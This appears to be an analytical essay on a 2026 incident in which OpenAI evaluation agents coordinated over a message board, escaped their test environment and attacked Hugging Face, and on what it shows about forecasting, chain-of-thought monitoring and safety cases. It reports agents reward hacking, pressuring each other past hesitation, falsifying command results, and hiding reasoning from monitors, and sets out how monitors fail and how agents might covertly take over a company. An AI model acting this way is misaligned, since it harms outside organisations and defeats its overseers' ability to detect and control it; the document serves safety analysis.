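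### What earlier evidence had predicted

Forecasts of capability were fairly good. In its first account of the attack, OpenAI (2026) pointed to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long and complex cyber operations. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, in which an attacker uses autonomous agents. No person had directed the attack, but at the time Hugging Face thought that somebody had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without any.

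There was less evidence about propensity. OpenAI's simulated coding tasks had indicated that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. Anthropic had reported related tendencies in its models, which turned out to have also broken into real organisations. However, Sol did little of the damage at Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model. Forecasts in system cards would not have covered that model, because system cards accompany releases and OpenAI never intended to release it.

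The best evidence came from the model's training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings, tested the limits of their tools and sent each other unauthorised messages. Training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. A researcher who had seen these trends in June could reasonably have predicted that the model would try to get round its restrictions in a hard test. But OpenAI measured the trends only after the attack, with monitors it had improved using what it knew by then.

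OpenAI also had a warning about the test itself, since ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Reward hacking was already well known, so it was predictable that agents given apparently impossible tasks would look for a way to cheat, though it was much harder to predict that they would do it together.

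Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, knew the outline of the attack but still misjudged it in five ways, which she lists in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She had expected fewer agents, less communication between them, and less effort to falsify records of what they had done. She had not expected agents to sacrifice their own tasks to help others. She had also assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, as OpenAI had concluded in July.

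The investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program checked for cheating, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the program would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Predicting the attack would have required foreseeing a false belief the agents formed during the test.

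Some questions about predictability remain open. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether such misbehaviour comes from particular training runs and whether it emerges suddenly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). The agreement with OpenAI left the model's training out of the July investigation, so outsiders depend on OpenAI's account of it. The agreement also excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

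### Agents that share what they learn

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly took part.

A test of isolated agents can't forecast how many will break in when agents share what they find. Suppose an agent working alone has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way into an outside system. If 1,000 agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, and on average one agent gets in. If the agents share every discovery, the chance of a first success is still 63%, but then all 1,000 can get in. The expected number of intruders rises from one to about 630, although no agent is any better at finding a way in.

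Sharing also reduces how much an evaluator learns from a large number of runs. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two agents, N agents give about as much information about the average failure rate as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective sample size is 91. If no agent failed, the 3/N rule would then give an upper bound of roughly 3.3% on the failure rate, instead of 0.3%. With a correlation of 0.9, the thousand agents would provide little more information than a single trial.

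The agents also changed one another's behaviour. One paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because this seemed to be outside its task. Another agent then posted permission to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued. No measurement of how agents respond to the original instructions would have captured this, because the decisive input came from another agent. Some agents recognised the activity as unethical and left. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication started as a generalisation from training agents to work together.

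Groups of agents also did things that the investigators thought no single agent of similar ability could have done. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A forecaster who assumed that each agent would try to maximise its own score would have considered this unlikely.

Live tools also connect separate runs, because one agent's actions can change the systems that later agents use. Axios reports that on 19 July a different OpenAI model, in a separate test, exploited something earlier agents had left behind. Simulating the tools separately for each task, as OpenAI does when it replays coding tasks, puts no real system at risk but can't show how one run affects the next.

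These connections make even an encouraging measurement hard to interpret. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If agents acted independently, a 100-fold reduction would leave seven attackers instead of 700. When agents recruit one another, seven might be too few to start an attack, or they might bring in hundreds more.

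### Tests before the release of Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute later tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra on simulated networks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block Astra's work on cyberattacks. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that its victims will later install.

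At such high rates, a small test is often enough. If Astra's true rate was 29.2%, ten independent runs would have shown the behaviour at least once about 97% of the time. For Sol, ten runs would have shown it only about half the time.

The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour. Both results could be right, because the tasks and safeguards differed. The Institute's figures also count completed attacks, so they depend on a model's ability as well as its propensity to attack. Sol might have attempted as many attacks as Astra and failed at more of them. To predict how Astra would behave in a customer's network, a developer would need to decide which test the customer's work resembled.

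In September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. This measurement, made before release, led the company to act, although its evidence from May and June had not. But cancelling the release means that nobody can check the forecast against the model's behaviour in public use, which could have shown whether the tests exaggerated the problem.

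### Monitoring the chain of thought

Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it had not applied them to the ExploitGym evaluations. The company says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly that their actions were unauthorised. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack in detail, so the claim doesn't show how well the system would detect something new.

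Someone also has to respond to the alert. The staff who received one on 27 June let the evaluation continue. When an alert is in the most severe category, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The chain of thought was especially useful in July because some of the other records were unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified results for the agents' commands. In every case they found, an agent was running a small and obvious test of this falsification technique. The agents wanted to deceive the scoring program, but Greenblatt writes in a summary of the investigation that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

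Even readable reasoning was difficult to analyse at this scale. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol search them. Sol made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. It had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For models in Astra's class, it requires monitoring of all tool use. But OpenAI has found that Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought, so the company is relying most heavily on this monitoring for models where it may be less informative.

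This could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad actions when the model mentions them in its reasoning and 50% when the monitor has only the actions to judge by. If the model mentions 80% of its bad actions, the monitor catches 86% of them. If the model mentions only 40%, the monitor catches 68%. The number of flags would drop by about a fifth even if the model misbehaved as often as before.

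Monitors that judge actions can make up for some of the loss. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer of agents' actions on some of the July transcripts and found that it would have flagged many dangerous steps. But such a reviewer needs accurate records, and the agents were learning to falsify them.

### When the first case is too costly

Monitoring can detect a harm only once it has begun. Suppose each case costs D, cases occur at a rate of λ per day, and the detection delay is d days. The expected cost before anyone can respond is then about

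D(1 + λd)

The 1 stands for the first case, and λd for the cases that follow before somebody notices. Better monitoring makes d smaller, but even instant detection leaves a harm of D. For the Medicare portal, D was small, and the break-in revealed a problem that OpenAI hadn't known about. If D is large enough, nothing developers learn from the first case could make it acceptable, so they have to rely on some kind of prediction.

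Cotra thinks AI companies may soon face a harm of that size. She expects that within about six months the most advanced agents will be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Such a group could influence the training of later models and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, people might lose control without noticing. She contrasts this with July, when the agents made little effort to hide from people, and doubts there will be another warning as clear.

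This is a personal judgement, and it extrapolates a long way from one incident. The agents in July were mostly working to pass a test, and agents that cooperate for that purpose wouldn't necessarily cooperate to take over a company. Cotra's mistaken expectations about July are a reason to doubt confident forecasts in this area, whether reassuring or alarming.

People who favour learning from observation can reply that smaller failures usually come before disasters. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". The first messages between agents appeared two months before the attack and harmed nobody, so OpenAI could have learned from them with almost no harm done. This approach requires somebody to recognise the small failures and act on them, which OpenAI did not do in time. The failures must also be visible, and agents that were better at hiding might not show any.

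### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A requirement that applied only before release would have come too late for the July attack, because the behaviour behind the attack arose during training, in a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

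The obvious objection is that a safety case is only as good as the predictions in it. A case for the July evaluation might have claimed that the agents could not harm outsiders, for four reasons:

- The test environment would keep them off the internet. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents got online anyway.
- Each agent would work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated.
- Monitors would detect misbehaviour. The chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these tests.
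- Staff would stop the test if something went wrong. In June, they had received an alert and let an evaluation continue.

When one of the four safeguards fails, others become more likely to fail. Agents that cooperate are better at escaping a test environment, and staff can't respond to a warning that a monitor never gives. If each safeguard had a one in ten chance of failing, all four would therefore fail together far more often than the once in 10,000 times expected if failures were independent.

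Writing the argument down would still have helped with some of these assumptions. Anyone who had to provide evidence for the third would have checked whether the monitors were on. Few people would have thought to question the second, but in late May a team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board. If someone had been responsible for gathering evidence against the safety case as well as for it, that observation might have reached the people who decided whether to continue.

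A safety case for a model like Astra would need strong evidence about how the model behaves when it has a chance to break its limits. The developer would also have to show how much misbehaviour the monitors miss, for example by training a model to misbehave without mentioning it in its chain of thought and measuring how often the monitors catch it.
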